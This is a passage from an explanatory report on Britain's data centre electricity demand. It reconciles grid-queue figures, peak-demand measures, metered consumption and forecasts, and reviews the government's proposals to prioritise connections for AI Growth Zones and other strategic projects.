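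The table converts the two energy estimates into power so they can be compared with the others. The National's 63 TWh implies about 12 GW, including cooling, at 60% use. SourceMaterial's 153 TWh implies at least 17.5 GW, because that much capacity would have to run at full power all year to use it.

| Count | Planned capacity |
|---|---|
| Computer Weekly | 8.1 GW |
| CITP | 11.8 GW |
| The National | about 12 GW (68 of 120 projects) |
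| SourceMaterial and Investigate Europe | at least 17.5 GW |
| Alexander | nearly 20 GW |
| Ofgem's grid queue, December 2026 | 75.8 GW |

The SourceMaterial estimate may be somewhat high. Its total of 165 TWh for existing and proposed sites implies that existing data centres use 12 TWh a year, whereas The National quotes a NESO estimate of 7.6 TWh for 2025. Schmidt and Joyner say that developers are unlikely to complete every announced project, and Business Quarter describes the British figure as a conditional scenario, not a forecast.

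Excluding SourceMaterial's figure, which is only a minimum, the public counts total about a tenth to a quarter of the grid queue. The rest is not necessarily speculative. Alexander's figures leave out cooling, while a grid contract has to cover the whole site. Developers may also keep early plans secret, and those with connection dates in the 2030s may not have applied for planning permission yet.

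Alexander's dataset comes closest to measuring who is behind the projects. Of the nearly 20 GW of publicly known capacity, only 5.3 GW, roughly a quarter, came from companies that already operate data centres. The rest came from others, such as estate agents and infrastructure companies. This supports Ofgem's claim that many people are preparing sites for a much smaller number of companies that could use them. It doesn't show how much of the capacity is speculative, because some of the other projects will find an experienced operator and some of the operators' own projects will fail to get permission.

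Planning records are a better test of projects that are due to connect soon. Computer Weekly counted 4.9 GW of capacity by 2030 from existing sites and projects with planning consent. About 1.6 GW of this is from existing sites, so only 3.3 GW is new, compared with the 8.2 GW due to connect to the grid by then. Different ways of measuring capacity may explain part of the gap. But Computer Weekly assumes that a data centre takes three years to build, so one opening in 2030 would need to be started in 2027. Unless many more projects get permission very soon, much of the 8.2 GW will probably be late.

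## Metered demand: Britain's peak and what data centres draw

The 45 GW peak also needs checking, because Ofgem has given the same figure for two different periods. In February, Ofgem called it the peak on 11 February 2026 and linked to a web page run by Elexon, which settles payments in Britain's electricity market. In July, Ofgem called it the peak for 2025/26 and cited NESO's metering.

NESO's records support the July version. Its *Triads 2025/26* gives the winter's highest demand as 45,004 MW, in the half hour ending at 5.30 pm on 5 January 2026. NESO's *Triad calculation methodology* defines triads as the three half hours of highest demand between November and February that are at least ten clear days apart. NESO uses them to set transmission charges for customers with half-hourly meters.

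NESO's figure for 11 February is only 38,741 MW, the lowest of any weekday that week, so Ofgem must have used a different measure in February. Elexon publishes a broader one, which also counts exports, the power storage plants use to pump water uphill, and some of the power stations' own consumption, according to Modo Energy's *GB transmission demand data is available in Ko*. These extras would have to total about 6 GW to explain the difference, which is a lot but possible on a day of heavy exports, because Britain's cables to neighbouring countries can carry about 10 GW. Ofgem's link also led to Elexon's demand forecasts, so the 45 GW may have been a forecast. Either way, the two 45 GW figures seem to match by coincidence.

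### Why government statistics give 51.5 GW

NESO also publishes a higher figure for the same evening. Its *Winter Review and Consultation 2025/26* (2026) puts peak "National Demand" on 5 January at 47.3 GW, the highest since March 2018. The government's winter peak for 2025 is higher still, at 51.5 GW, according to Martin (2026) in *Chapter 5*, the electricity chapter of the Digest of UK Energy Statistics (DUKES).

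| Measure | Area | Peak | Is 50 GW higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NESO, Triad demand | Great Britain | 45.0 GW | Yes |
| NESO, National Demand | Great Britain | 47.3 GW | Yes |
| DUKES, winter peak | United Kingdom | 51.5 GW | No |

Several differences in what the measures count help to explain the gap:

- NESO's figures leave out Northern Ireland, which has its own system operator. An older edition of the government series, which Statista's *Simultaneous maximum load met by the major power producers* reproduces, gives Northern Ireland's peak as 1.46 GW in 2022.
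- National Demand leaves out exports, the charging of storage and the power stations' own consumption. On 5 January strong winds allowed Great Britain to export throughout the peak, so power stations were producing more than British consumers used.
- Small generators on the distribution networks, such as local wind farms, supply customers nearby. NESO can't usually see this power directly, and it appears in NESO's figures as lower demand.

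Adding Northern Ireland to the 47.3 GW gives about 48.8 GW, which is still 2.7 GW below the 51.5 GW. Exports and the power stations' own consumption could plausibly account for most of that gap. Local generators probably explain less of it, because the government series seems to cover only load met by the major power producers, so it also leaves out many small generators. This is a rough reconstruction. Martin does not define the 51.5 GW or give its date, so it may refer to a different evening.

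The 2.3 GW difference between NESO's two figures is harder to explain. NESO takes the Triads from the meters used to bill customers and National Demand from real-time operational metering. Electricity lost in the transmission lines may be counted in only one of the figures.

The 47.3 GW peak is probably the fairest figure to compare with a queue of British projects, since it covers only Great Britain and excludes exports. The 50 GW of data centres in NESO's survey would exceed it by about 6%, so the headline was right on NESO's measures but not on the government's. The choice of peak matters much less for the later counts of 73 GW and 75.8 GW, which exceed all three peak figures. Campbell described the December queue as 150% of peak demand, using the government's 51.5 GW. Using Ofgem's 45 GW, the figure would have been 168%.

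NESO plans for a peak well above any of these. Its *Winter Outlook 2025/26* gives a safety margin of 6.1 GW, or 10.0% of "average cold spell" peak demand, which implies a peak of about 61 GW. This figure is a planning estimate rather than a meter reading, and it seems to include demand that local generators would meet.

Weather alone can move the peak by several gigawatts. NESO estimates that last winter's highest National Demand would have been 44.2 GW in normal weather, about 3 GW below the actual peak.

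### Higher peaks in the past

A 50 GW queue of proposed data centres would not have exceeded Britain's peak demand in the winters of 2010/11 or 2014/15. NESO's *2014-15 Triads* (2015) records a peak of 51,276 MW on 19 January 2015. For 2010/11, NESO records 53,685 MW as early as 22 November, nearly 9 GW more than last winter's highest Triad.

Part of the fall since then reflects lower consumption. According to Electric Insights' *AI and data centres push up Britain's electricity demand*, annual demand has dropped by more than a fifth since 2005, although it has grown for the past two years. Another part of the fall probably reflects the growth of local generation, which lowers the demand NESO sees without consumers using any less.

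The old peaks don't show that the grid now has 9 GW to spare. The last coal power station closed in September 2024, and Martin reports that fossil fuel capacity is down 23 GW since 2000. The transmission lines that served the old peaks may also be in the wrong places for new data centres.

### What data centres use now

Until this year, most estimates of data centre consumption started from the size of the buildings. Shah (2026) used electricity meters instead in *Data centre electricity consumption in Great Britain, 2020*, an article in the government's *Energy Trends* series. Shah compiled a list of data centres from an internal government dataset, operators' websites and industry directories, then matched them to meters by hand. Matching by hand was necessary because addresses are often out of date or lack a building number, and missing one very large site could distort the total.

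The 242 data centres with matched meters used 4.5 TWh in 2024, about 2% of the 249.2 TWh that Great Britain took from the grid. Their average draw over the year was about 0.5 GW. If they drew the same amount on winter evenings, they accounted for about 1% of peak demand.

Data centres' consumption rose by 1.3 TWh, or 41%, between 2020 and 2024, from about 3.2 TWh. (Martin gives the 2020 figure as 1.3 TWh, but this seems to confuse the starting point with the increase.) Most of the growth was in Slough, just west of London, where use doubled, and in the neighbouring London borough of Hillingdon, where it grew fivefold. Data centres now use 65% of Slough's grid electricity, so their 2% share nationally is a poor guide to their effect on a local network.

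Shah's total is probably a little low for the data centres it is meant to cover, because another 17 had no identifiable meter and some small ones will be missing from the list. A larger omission is "enterprise" data centres, which companies run for their own use, such as a bank's server hall. Shah left these out deliberately.

Other estimates are higher:

| Estimate | Year | Consumption or share |
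|---|---|---|
| Shah, from meters | 2023 | 4.1 TWh |
| NESO, from capacity | 2023 | 7.6 TWh |
| Shah, from meters | 2024 | 4.5 TWh (2%) |
| Electric Insights | around 2025 | 2.5% |
| International Data Center Association | around 2026 | 6% |

NESO arrived at 7.6 TWh by estimating how much capacity existed and assuming how much of it was in use. Metered consumption for the same year was a little over half that. Enterprise sites might explain part of the difference, but NESO probably also assumed that too much of the capacity was in use. Its estimates seem to have moved closer to the metered figure since. The law firm BCLP quotes a NESO figure of 5 TWh for 2025, and Anthony at GridteamAI (2026) quotes 5.4 TWh for 2026 in *Britain's data centre boom is a queue*.

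The 6% figure, which City AM's *Britain's data centres are eating the grid* attributes to the International Data Center Association, is very hard to reconcile with metered consumption. Six per cent of Great Britain's grid electricity would be about 15 TWh. Enterprise sites would have to use over 10 TWh of that, more than twice as much as all commercial data centres combined. City AM also writes that London's data centres use 69% more power than the city's 3.49 million homes. At average British household consumption, those homes would use roughly 12 TWh a year, which would put London's data centres at around 20 TWh, compared with 1.7 TWh in Shah's meter data.

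### Where the 2 GW figure comes from

News reports and official documents often say that Britain has about 2 GW of data centres. Anthony at GridteamAI traces this figure to two sources. The government's draft National Policy Statement for data centres, a planning document, counts more than 220 sites with "around 2 GW of capacity". A NESO data table gives 2.0 GW connected in Great Britain in 2025.

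Alexander points out that the government has not published the data behind its figure, so outsiders cannot check it directly. Alexander's own dataset has 154 operating sites totalling just over 2.1 GW.

The two totals agree less closely than they seem to. Alexander's 2.1 GW leaves out cooling, so the same sites would need grid connections of more than that. If the government's 2 GW includes cooling, it implies a somewhat smaller industry than Alexander's figure does. Computer Weekly's count is lower, at about 1.6 GW. Given these differences, 2 GW is best treated as correct to within perhaps half a gigawatt.

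### How much of the capacity is in use

Alexander and The Lead, the news outlet that published the analysis, reported in October that much of today's data centre capacity sits unused. A simple way to check this is to divide metered consumption by connected capacity. An average draw of 0.5 GW is about a quarter of 2 GW, or about a third of Computer Weekly's 1.6 GW. Both fractions are slightly too low if the capacity includes enterprise sites, because Shah's consumption figure excludes them.

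UK Power Networks, which distributes electricity in London, the South East and the East of England, has published more direct evidence. Its *Data Centre Profiles* gives half-hourly readings from January 2023 onwards for anonymous data centres in its area. The company divides the power each site took from the grid by the maximum it was entitled to take.

Computer Weekly analysed the readings for 96 sites up to April 2026 and found that they used just over 20% of their booked capacity on average. The 12 sites with the highest-voltage connections, which are probably the largest, used 12%. The 24 low-voltage sites, which are typically server rooms and small data centres, used 18%, so the 60 in between must have averaged somewhat more than 20%.

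| Evidence | Average draw as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Official meters for 2024, against about 2 GW | about 26% |
| UK Power Networks, all 96 sites | just over 20% |
| UK Power Networks, 12 highest-voltage sites | 12% |
| NESO's forecast for 2030 | just under 50% |

If the 20% average gives every site equal weight, the share of total booked capacity in use would be lower than 20%, because the sites with the most capacity use the smallest share of it. UK Power Networks also excluded sites that drew no power all year, which raises the average.

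The company's formula might instead understate how much of their capacity sites use, because it adds together the maximum capacity at all of a site's meters. If a data centre has two separate supplies, each large enough to run the whole building in case the other fails, it could never appear more than 50% used, even with every server running at full capacity. It is unclear how many of the 96 sites have this arrangement. The data also exclude Slough, the country's largest cluster, which gets its power from SSEN.

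Even with these problems, readings from two separate sets of meters suggest that data centres use between a fifth and a third of their capacity on average. This supports Alexander's claim if "unused" means that the power is not flowing. The buildings aren't necessarily empty, though, and the power isn't necessarily available to anyone else, because the operators have contracts for it and may need it later.

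### Why operators book more than they use

Data centre operators have several good reasons to hold more capacity than they draw.

One reason is reliability. Customers expect a data centre to keep running when equipment fails, so operators install spare power and cooling equipment and often arrange a second supply. They also size the connection for the worst case, with every server busy on the hottest day of the year. Computer Weekly found that power use at the smallest sites jumped during the heatwaves of July and August 2025. It explains that older air-conditioning units can draw two or three times their normal power when the temperature passes 30°C. Britain's demand peaks on cold evenings, when the capacity reserved for hot-weather cooling is idle.

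Data centres also fill slowly. When an operator opens a new phase, its booked capacity rises at once, but customers install servers over months or years. Computer Weekly attributes a sudden drop in the largest sites' rate of use in September and October 2023 to this lag. At the time, buyers waited 36 to 52 weeks for servers containing Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

Operators also book power early because they fear they won't get it later. In July 2022 the Greater London Authority warned developers that major schemes in three west London boroughs could face delays of up to a decade. An operator that expected to grow had good reason to ask for more than it needed that year. Ofgem sees the same incentive in the queue, but here it affects existing data centres.

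Computer Weekly's explanations are partly guesswork, since the sites are anonymous and the magazine matched changes in the data to events in the news. Some of the matches are weak. For example, it links a large spike in late March 2026 to Ofgem's "deadline" of 13 March, and suggests that operators were using power to avoid losing their capacity. But 13 March was only the last day for comments on the call for input, and no operator stood to lose capacity then.

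From November 2025, electricity use at the largest sites became higher and more erratic, which Computer Weekly attributes to the first British clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. These chips are expensive, so companies that train AI models have a strong reason to keep them busy. New AI data centres may therefore use a larger share of their capacity than today's sites, many of which house ordinary business computing. There is still little evidence of this in Britain.

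### From contracted capacity to peak demand

These figures make it possible to turn a queue into a rough estimate of extra demand:

added peak = contracted capacity × share built × share of capacity drawn at the system peak

As an illustration, if developers built 30% of the 50 GW and the finished sites drew 60% of their capacity at the winter peak, they would draw 9 GW (50 × 0.3 × 0.6). This would raise National Demand from 47.3 GW to about 56 GW.

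Both percentages are assumptions, not forecasts. The queue records contain no reliable figure for the share that developers will build. The 60% is well above what today's data centres use because it allows for busier AI sites. The table shows how the answer changes with different percentages.

| Contracted capacity | Share built | Share drawn at peak | Added peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GW | 30% | 60% | 9 GW |
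| 50 GW | 30% | 25% (close to today's average) | 3.8 GW |
| 50 GW | 10% | 60% | 3 GW |
| 50 GW | 60% | 60% | 18 GW |
| 75.8 GW (December count) | 30% | 60% | 13.6 GW |
| 8.2 GW (due to connect by 2030) | 100% | 60% | 4.9 GW |
| 50 GW | 100% | 100% | 50 GW |

The formula multiplies its factors, so halving any one of them halves the result. Uncertainty about use therefore matters about as much as uncertainty about building. Raising use from 25% to 60% more than doubles the added peak for the same number of data centres. Doubling Britain's peak would take another 45 GW. For a 50 GW queue to add that much, the share built and the share of capacity used would have to multiply to 90%. For example, developers would have to build about 95% of the projects and run them at about 95% of capacity on the same evening.

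The factors are not quite independent. If developers build only a few of the projects, those sites will probably fill faster because customers will have fewer places to put their servers. The share of its capacity that a site draws will also change over time, perhaps from 15% in its first winter to 60% in its fifth.

The formula leaves out two things that could lower the answer. Some customers will move their computing from old data centres to new ones, so part of the new demand will replace existing demand. Some operators may also agree to cut their consumption at peak times.

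Network companies still face a problem even if the estimate of the national peak is low. A company that has promised a site 200 MW at any time must be able to deliver it, even if the site normally draws 40 MW. The full contracted capacity therefore matters when engineers size a local substation, whereas the amount drawn at the peak determines how many power stations the country needs.

### Would the projects double electricity use?

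Peak demand measures power, while electricity use normally means energy over a whole year, so comparing 50 GW with 45 GW does not show that data centres would double Britain's electricity use.

If the data centres drew all 50 GW all year, they would use 438 TWh (50 GW × 8,760 hours). Martin puts total UK electricity demand in 2025 at 323 TWh, including losses and the energy industry's own use, and final users' consumption at 275.5 TWh. In this extreme case, data centres would add 136% to total annual demand.

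The increase is larger than the comparison of peaks suggests because ordinary demand falls at night and in summer, while these hypothetical data centres would draw constant power. UK demand averages about 37 GW over the year, so the data centres would double annual demand if they drew about 37 GW on average, or 74% of the total capacity in NESO's survey.

The illustrative case gives a much smaller figure. The 15 GW of finished data centres, drawing 9 GW all year, would use about 79 TWh and add roughly a quarter to total UK demand. At a 25% rate of use, which is close to today's average, they would use about 33 TWh and add a tenth. That is still around seven times the metered use Shah reports for 2024.

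## Forecasts of data centre demand and the plan to prioritise projects

To decide what to build, network companies need to know how many data centres will open and how much power they will draw. NESO estimates both in its *Future Energy Scenarios*, an annual set of projections for Britain's energy system. NESO told Parliament that the 2025 edition explored capacities from 3.7 to 6.3 GW in 2030. Its ten-year forecast falls within that range, at 5.2 GW, with electricity use of just over 20 TWh.

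NESO models several "pathways" for 2050, which are consistent scenarios for how Britain might change its energy supply, rather than giving a single forecast. A chart in FTI Consulting's *How Datacentres Play a Dynamic Role in the Energy Transition* (2026) shows data centres using 30.3, 51.2, 65.3 or 70.6 TWh in 2050, depending on the pathway.

The UK government's figure is 6 GW by 2030, which HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) presents as the capacity Britain needs to protect its national interest and have secure access to AI models. NESO is instead estimating what developers will build, so the two figures can differ a lot without either being wrong.

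There are few independent forecasts for Britain to compare with these. In a personal blog post, *Data Centres' Dilution Dividend*, Boswall assumes the government's ambition is met and calculates that growth from 1.6 GW to 6 GW would add 45 TWh of annual demand by 2030. The trade association Energy UK (2026) cites projections that data centres could make up 12% of British electricity demand by 2050. The government expects total demand to more than double by then, so 12% would be more than 70 TWh, close to NESO's highest pathway.

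The table compares these figures with the queue. NESO's forecast for 2030 works out at about 3.85 TWh per gigawatt, which means that data centres use 44% of their capacity on average. The numbers in italics are converted at that rate.

| Estimate | Year | Capacity (GW) | Energy (TWh a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NESO, range | 2030 | 3.7 to 6.3 | *14 to 24* |
| NESO, ten-year forecast | 2030 | 5.2 | just over 20 |
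| HM Treasury, estimated need | 2030 | 6 | *23* |
| Boswall | 2030 | 6 | 45 more than now |
| Straight line between NESO's figures | 2035 | *6 to 8.5* | *23 to 33* |
| NESO's pathways, from FTI Consulting | 2050 | *8 to 18* | 30 to 71 |
| Queue due to connect by 2030 | 2030 | 8.2 | *32* |
| Whole queue, July and December counts | various | 73 to 75.8 | *281 to 292* |

The 2035 row is only an interpolation, and NESO's pathways may well rise faster in the early years. The two queue rows leave out the roughly 2 GW of existing data centres, which the forecasts include.

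### Why the forecasts differ

Much of the disagreement is about how much of their capacity data centres will use. Boswall's 45 TWh is more than twice the annual demand in NESO's ten-year forecast, although the two capacities are similar. An extra 4.4 GW running at full power all year would use only about 39 TWh, so Boswall's figure is possible only if the 4.4 GW covers just the computing equipment, not the whole site. Cooling could add 30%, and the sites would then have to run at about 90% of capacity, compared with about a quarter at existing British data centres.

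NESO's assumption may also be too high. If its 5.2 GW ran at the 26% rate implied by official meter readings, it would use about 12 TWh in 2030. NESO told Parliament that its next forecast, due in summer 2026, could show more capacity but lower annual energy demand because of updated information on use.

Sources also disagree about what the government's 6 GW figure covers. Clark and colleagues, and Boswall, who traces it to the government's UK Compute Roadmap, take it to mean total data centre capacity. The Treasury calls it "AI data centre capacity". Most of the existing 2 GW does ordinary business computing, so on the Treasury's wording Britain might need nearly 8 GW in all. Developers would have to open about half of the 8.2 GW in the queue due by 2030 to reach a total of 6 GW, but nearly three quarters of it to add 6 GW for AI.

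According to the same Commons Library briefing, data centres use about 2.5% of UK electricity, and their consumption is expected to rise fourfold by 2030. Four times 2.5% of current demand is around 30 TWh. But NESO recently estimated current use at about 5 TWh and forecasts 20 TWh for 2030, which is also a fourfold rise. The briefing's fourfold figure probably comes from this lower starting point, so applying it to the 2.5% would probably overstate demand in 2030.

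The range of forecasts becomes very wide after 2030. BeBeez's *UK grid operator high uncertainty on data center growth makes forecasting hard* quotes NESO as attributing the 2050 range of 30 to 71 TWh to high uncertainty about growth. It is also unclear where data centres will be built. Banks want them close to London because even small delays in sending data cost them money. Some AI computing may not need to be near its users, so developers could put it in Scotland or abroad.

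The uncertainty is probably wider than the range across NESO's pathways. NESO defines the pathways by how flexibly consumers use energy and by the mix of hydrogen and electricity that replaces fossil fuels. It designs them as credible routes to net zero in 2050, so they are not meant to show the highest or lowest plausible number of data centres.

### How earlier estimates have fared

NESO's forecast of data centre demand in 2030 started from too high an estimate of existing demand. The 2025 edition put existing demand at 7.6 TWh, from 2.4 GW of connected sites. This was well above metered consumption, and NESO has since lowered both figures.

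Past growth was also much slower than the forecasts require. Metered consumption rose by about 9% a year between 2020 and 2024. At that rate, commercial data centres would use 7.5 TWh in 2030. Their consumption would have to grow by 28% a year to rise from 4.5 TWh in 2024 to 20 TWh in 2030.

The forecast could still prove right. Most of those four years came before the current wave of AI investment, and electricity use at the largest sites around London rose noticeably in late 2025. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) forecasts that data centres' electricity demand worldwide will quadruple by 2035. NESO expects about the same growth in Britain five years sooner, which seems optimistic given how many developers there are waiting for a grid connection.

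Computer Weekly's count from planning records put existing sites and projects with planning consent at 4.9 GW by 2030. That is within NESO's range, though a little below its forecast, and more than 1 GW short of the government's target.

### Does the queue exceed every forecast?

In November 2025 Ofgem wrote that the whole queue, 125 GW of demand, had exceeded even the most ambitious forecasts. In March 2026 the UK government made the same claim about data centres alone, calling the 50 GW in NESO's survey "far beyond all current projections of future growth for the sector".

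The forecasts here support both claims. If Britain's peak doubled along with its annual demand, it would rise by about 47 GW, far less than 125 GW. Much of that growth would also come from electric cars and heat pumps in people's homes, which are not part of the queue for large connections.

The top of NESO's range for data centre capacity in 2030 is 6.3 GW. Existing sites and the queued projects due by then would total about 10 GW. The whole queue is roughly four times the capacity needed in NESO's highest pathway for 2050, assuming data centres use 44% of their capacity.

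The margin depends on that 44%, though. The 70.6 TWh in the highest pathway is an average draw of about 8 GW. Data centres now use roughly 25% of their contracted capacity, so they would need 32 GW of it to draw that much, which is still less than half of the queue. If they used only 12%, as UK Power Networks' largest sites do, they would need 67 GW, nearly as much as developers have requested. A mature industry is very unlikely to leave so much capacity idle for decades. Still, part of the gap between the queue and the forecasts exists because developers book far more power than their sites draw, and that part would remain even if every project were genuine.

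### How the government would reorder the queue

A forecast can show that the queue is too long, but not which projects to connect first. On 11 March 2026, the government proposed a way to prioritise them in its consultation on strategic demand, which sets out the Plan part of the reforms. At present, when projects in a batch compete for the same capacity, their order can depend on when each developer obtained land rights.

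The government would change this with the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025. Under section 18, ministers can designate a published document as a strategic plan, which NESO and the network companies then have to "have regard to" when they manage connections. The government intends to put a list of strategically important projects, including the AI Growth Zones, in such a plan. It would use section 14 to rewrite the industry's codes and licences so that NESO could act on the list in three ways.

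The government gives an example of how capacity could be reallocated when a project drops out of the connection queue. A 200 MW AI data centre has a connection date of 2033 but wants to connect in 2029. Ahead of it are another 200 MW data centre, due in 2029, and a 100 MW one, due in 2031. If the data centre due in 2029 dropped out, under current rules NESO would offer the freed capacity to the 100 MW project, and the AI data centre would get half of its power in 2031 and the rest in 2033. If ministers had designated the AI data centre, NESO would instead invite it to reapply for all 200 MW in 2029. The 100 MW project would keep its 2031 date but lose the chance to connect two years earlier.

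Suppose the government wants an AI Growth Zone in an area that could supply 500 MW by 2034. A developer is interested but has no land and has not applied for a connection. NESO would reserve a place in the queue as though the project had already passed the readiness test, and the transmission owner would start building. NESO would provide the financial security until the developer bought the land and took over the agreement.

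In an example of how projects are ranked within a batch, a green steel plant needs 100 MW by 2033 and applies alongside six other projects. Only the first three can connect before the area needs new lines, which will not be ready until 2038. The plant ranks fifth because it obtained its land rights later than most of the others, so it would have to wait until 2038. Designation would move it to first place and give it a 2033 connection.

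The government doesn't mention what happens to the project that would have been third. If the network still has room for only three, that project drops to fourth and waits five more years. It would not lose a firm 2033 offer, because the whole batch is still being assessed, but the delay could easily end the project.

Ministers are also considering a much broader change, in which a future data centre strategy would set targets for each region, and NESO and the network companies would align data centre connections with them. In effect, data centres would face the "needed" test that currently applies to power stations but not to them. The government has suggested protecting viable data centres that are already at an advanced stage.

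The amount of new capacity allowed would then depend heavily on the choice of forecast. A national target of 6 GW would allow about 4 GW of new capacity, or roughly 5% of the December queue, while a target based on NESO's highest pathway for 2050 would allow a little over 20%. Ministers could turn away data centres that have customers and funding if they set the targets too low, and network companies could build lines that nobody uses if the targets are too high.

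### How ministers would choose

The consultation does not settle how the government will pick projects for its list, but it describes the selection process for an existing scheme, the Connections Accelerator Service. The service began a pilot in December 2025 and helps a small number of important projects seek earlier connections. A government department or regional mayoral authority must sponsor each project. Officials then score it from 1 to 4 on either economic criteria (investment, long-term jobs and fit with the Industrial Strategy) or social criteria, and can add a boost for national security or exceptional public interest.

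Data centres would do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. Clark and colleagues cite a £10 billion campus in Blyth, Northumberland, whose backers expect it to create 400 permanent on-site jobs, or one for every £25 million. A factory or port would usually employ far more people for the same money. The result for a data centre could therefore depend on how officials weigh investment against jobs, or on whether they apply the boost.

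Officials consider where a project would sit on the grid only at the last stage, when they sort successful projects into regional lists and assess what local networks can support. This is odd, because location is one of the best reasons for the government to intervene. NESO's chief executive, Fintan Slye, argues in *Growing energy demand in Scotland could help lower long-term bills* that planning where data centres go could reduce pressure on the network and make better use of Scottish renewable power. A first-come queue can't do that, and neither can a scoring system based mainly on jobs and investment. The proposed regional targets could, but the government expects to introduce them only in a second phase.

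### AI Growth Zones, the Covenant and planning policy

The government has designated five AI Growth Zones, which Clark and colleagues describe as places capable of supporting data centres of more than 500 MW. If each zone had just 500 MW of data centres by 2030, they would provide 2.5 GW, well over half of the extra capacity needed to reach a total of 6 GW. In November 2025 the government promised the zones reserved and reallocated grid capacity, and said it would work with Ofgem on letting their developers build high-voltage equipment. Zones in some regions also qualify for cheaper electricity.

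The Data Centre Covenant followed on 28 October 2026 as part of a Budget package. In *Data Centre Covenant*, Woollacott (2026) describes the package as an attempt to increase data centre construction while keeping the support of local communities. The covenant sets five tests, covering energy bills, local investment, environmental standards, jobs and national security. The tests are voluntary, but a "strategic" data centre must meet them to get faster access to the grid and help with planning. Clark and colleagues add that "exceptionally strategic" sites will be able to run their own generators, such as gas turbines, while they wait for a connection.

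Two of the Covenant's conditions would help with the problems in the queue. One is that data centres make credible commitments for the capacity they request, which is also the aim of Ofgem's proposed commitment fee. The other is that strategic sites publish their energy use every year. This would give NESO much better evidence of how hard large AI data centres run, which is the assumption its forecasts depend on most.

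New sites also have to aim for a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or better, meaning that the whole building draws no more than 1.3 times the power its computing equipment uses. At 1.3, 6 GW of computing would require 7.8 GW from the grid, so the government should say whether its 6 GW target refers to the computing equipment alone or to the total drawn from the grid.

Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026) points out that the Covenant does not define "strategic". A developer can therefore work out what passing the tests would cost but not whether it would bring a faster connection.

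On the same day, the government published the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026). It would guide decisions on data centres in England that use the planning system for nationally significant infrastructure, in which a minister decides instead of the local council. According to a minister's statement to the UK Parliament, developers have to ask to enter this system, and the Secretary of State must agree that their project is nationally significant.

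According to the law firm CMS's *Delivering AI Growth Zones*, the government committed in November 2025 to consult on the draft within three months, but took more than eleven. The public consultation is open until 8 January 2027, and a parliamentary committee is also examining the draft. Ofgem's director general for infrastructure gave evidence to the committee on 7 December and drew attention to the 75.8 GW queue.

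Planning permission and a grid connection are separate decisions, and a data centre needs both. A project could win national planning consent and still have a connection date in the late 2030s. A designated project could get a 2029 connection and then fail to get permission. The government's measures are also at very different stages:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Powers to change codes and designate plans | Law since December 2025 |
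| Five AI Growth Zones | Designated |
| Option to seek national planning consent | Available |
| 6 GW by 2030 | Government estimate of need |
| Data Centre Covenant | Published, voluntary, "strategic" undefined |
| Reserving, reallocating and ranking | Proposed in March 2026 |
| Regional targets for data centre connections | Under consideration for a second phase |
| National Policy Statement | Draft, open for comment |
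| Compulsory flexibility, auctions of capacity | Government has asked for views |

The UK government promised a summary of the responses to its March proposals within 12 weeks of the 15 April deadline. In May it was still analysing the responses.

### The arguments over prioritising

The government mainly argues that a place in the queue is worth far more than it costs, so important projects end up behind speculative ones. This convincingly explains why the queue is too long, but it is a weaker argument for letting ministers choose, because a higher price would also deal with the problem. The consultation itself includes a question about auctions, in which capacity would go to the developers who bid the most.

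Unlike a priority list, an auction would let the largest technology companies easily outbid a port or a hospital, even where the port or hospital would benefit the public more. The Connections Accelerator Service already supports hospitals and prisons, and two of the four worked examples in the consultation are industrial projects with no connection to AI. Some form of public priority seems reasonable for users like these, but it's harder to see why a profitable AI company should get scarce capacity because officials gave it a high score.

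The Treasury justifies data centres on grounds of national resilience. It argues that the health service and the armed forces will come to rely on AI, and that Britain should not depend entirely on computers overseas. This is a good reason to want some AI capacity in Britain, but it does not show that 6 GW is the right amount, and it does little to help officials choose between two British sites.

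Developers have mixed feelings about the plan. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* expect faster connections to help some projects, but warn that unclear conditions could complicate investment decisions. Companies outside the priority list also worry that ministers could add a competitor at any time and move it ahead of them. The government says it will designate only a "considered number" of vital projects and keep the process open and fair for everyone else. It would also have to issue any direction before the application window closes, so developers would not lose their place halfway through an assessment. These limits help, but a published cap on designated capacity would probably reassure investors more.

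The government's draft licence changes also raise a concern about oversight, because they exempt its own choices from two steps that apply to NESO. When NESO designates a project under its existing powers, it must consult the public for at least 28 days and submit the decision to Ofgem, which can reject it. The energy secretary would instead have to name the project and explain how it fits a designated plan. Ministers are accountable to Parliament in a way that NESO isn't. That is a fair reason to give them the final word, but not to let them skip the consultation, particularly when large companies have a strong incentive to lobby for a place on the list.

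Energy companies are more worried about planning being done badly than about planning itself. Energy UK argues that data centres need careful strategic planning because decisions now about their design and location will have effects for decades. The government's timetable doesn't fit well with this, because ministers would start picking projects in the first phase and introduce regional targets in the second. The AI Growth Zones need power before 2030 and can't wait for a complete strategy, but this means ministers would choose the largest sites before anyone had decided how much data centre capacity each region should have.

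Campaigners object to the purpose of the policy. In February 2026 a group of civil society organisations wrote to the technology secretary to ask for a policy statement that properly addressed data centres' energy use and environmental effects (Foxglove, *Data centres National Policy Statement and environmental impact*, 2026). They were also concerned that the technology industry had already held talks with the government. In December Campbell, Foxglove's advocacy director, said the government's policies would give a "green light" to vast, power-hungry sites. Campbell pointed out that the 8.2 GW due by 2030 is about twice Scotland's peak demand.

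Like the February headlines, that comparison sets contracted capacity against actual demand. The government can also cite the Covenant's environmental tests, but the campaigners are right that these bind only developers who want special treatment, and that letting "exceptionally strategic" sites use gas turbines undermines their purpose. They are also right that prioritising could increase the total amount built. Moving one data centre ahead of another only changes the order, but reserving 500 MW for a Growth Zone prompts a transmission owner to build lines for a data centre that might otherwise never have come.

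Reservations also carry a financial risk. If the developer never arrived, consumers would probably pay for the unused equipment, because NESO would provide the security and it recovers its costs from network users. The government would also be holding a place for a project with no land, which is close to what it criticises speculative developers for doing, although its intentions are different and it would have to justify the reservation in public.

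The government expects reserving and reallocating capacity to have "modest effects" at first, and it has not yet quantified the costs or benefits. It claims that an earlier, informal version of the accelerator service secured or safeguarded more than £35 billion of investment, but it does not say how much of that would have gone ahead anyway.

Designating a project as strategically important can't speed up the construction of a substation. The project can use freed capacity only if it is nearby and of a suitable kind. Ofgem noted in June that projects unlikely to progress were delaying even those the government had designated. If developers of weak projects stay in the queue, ministers will have very little capacity to give to priority projects.

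## Trials of data centres that cut their power use on request

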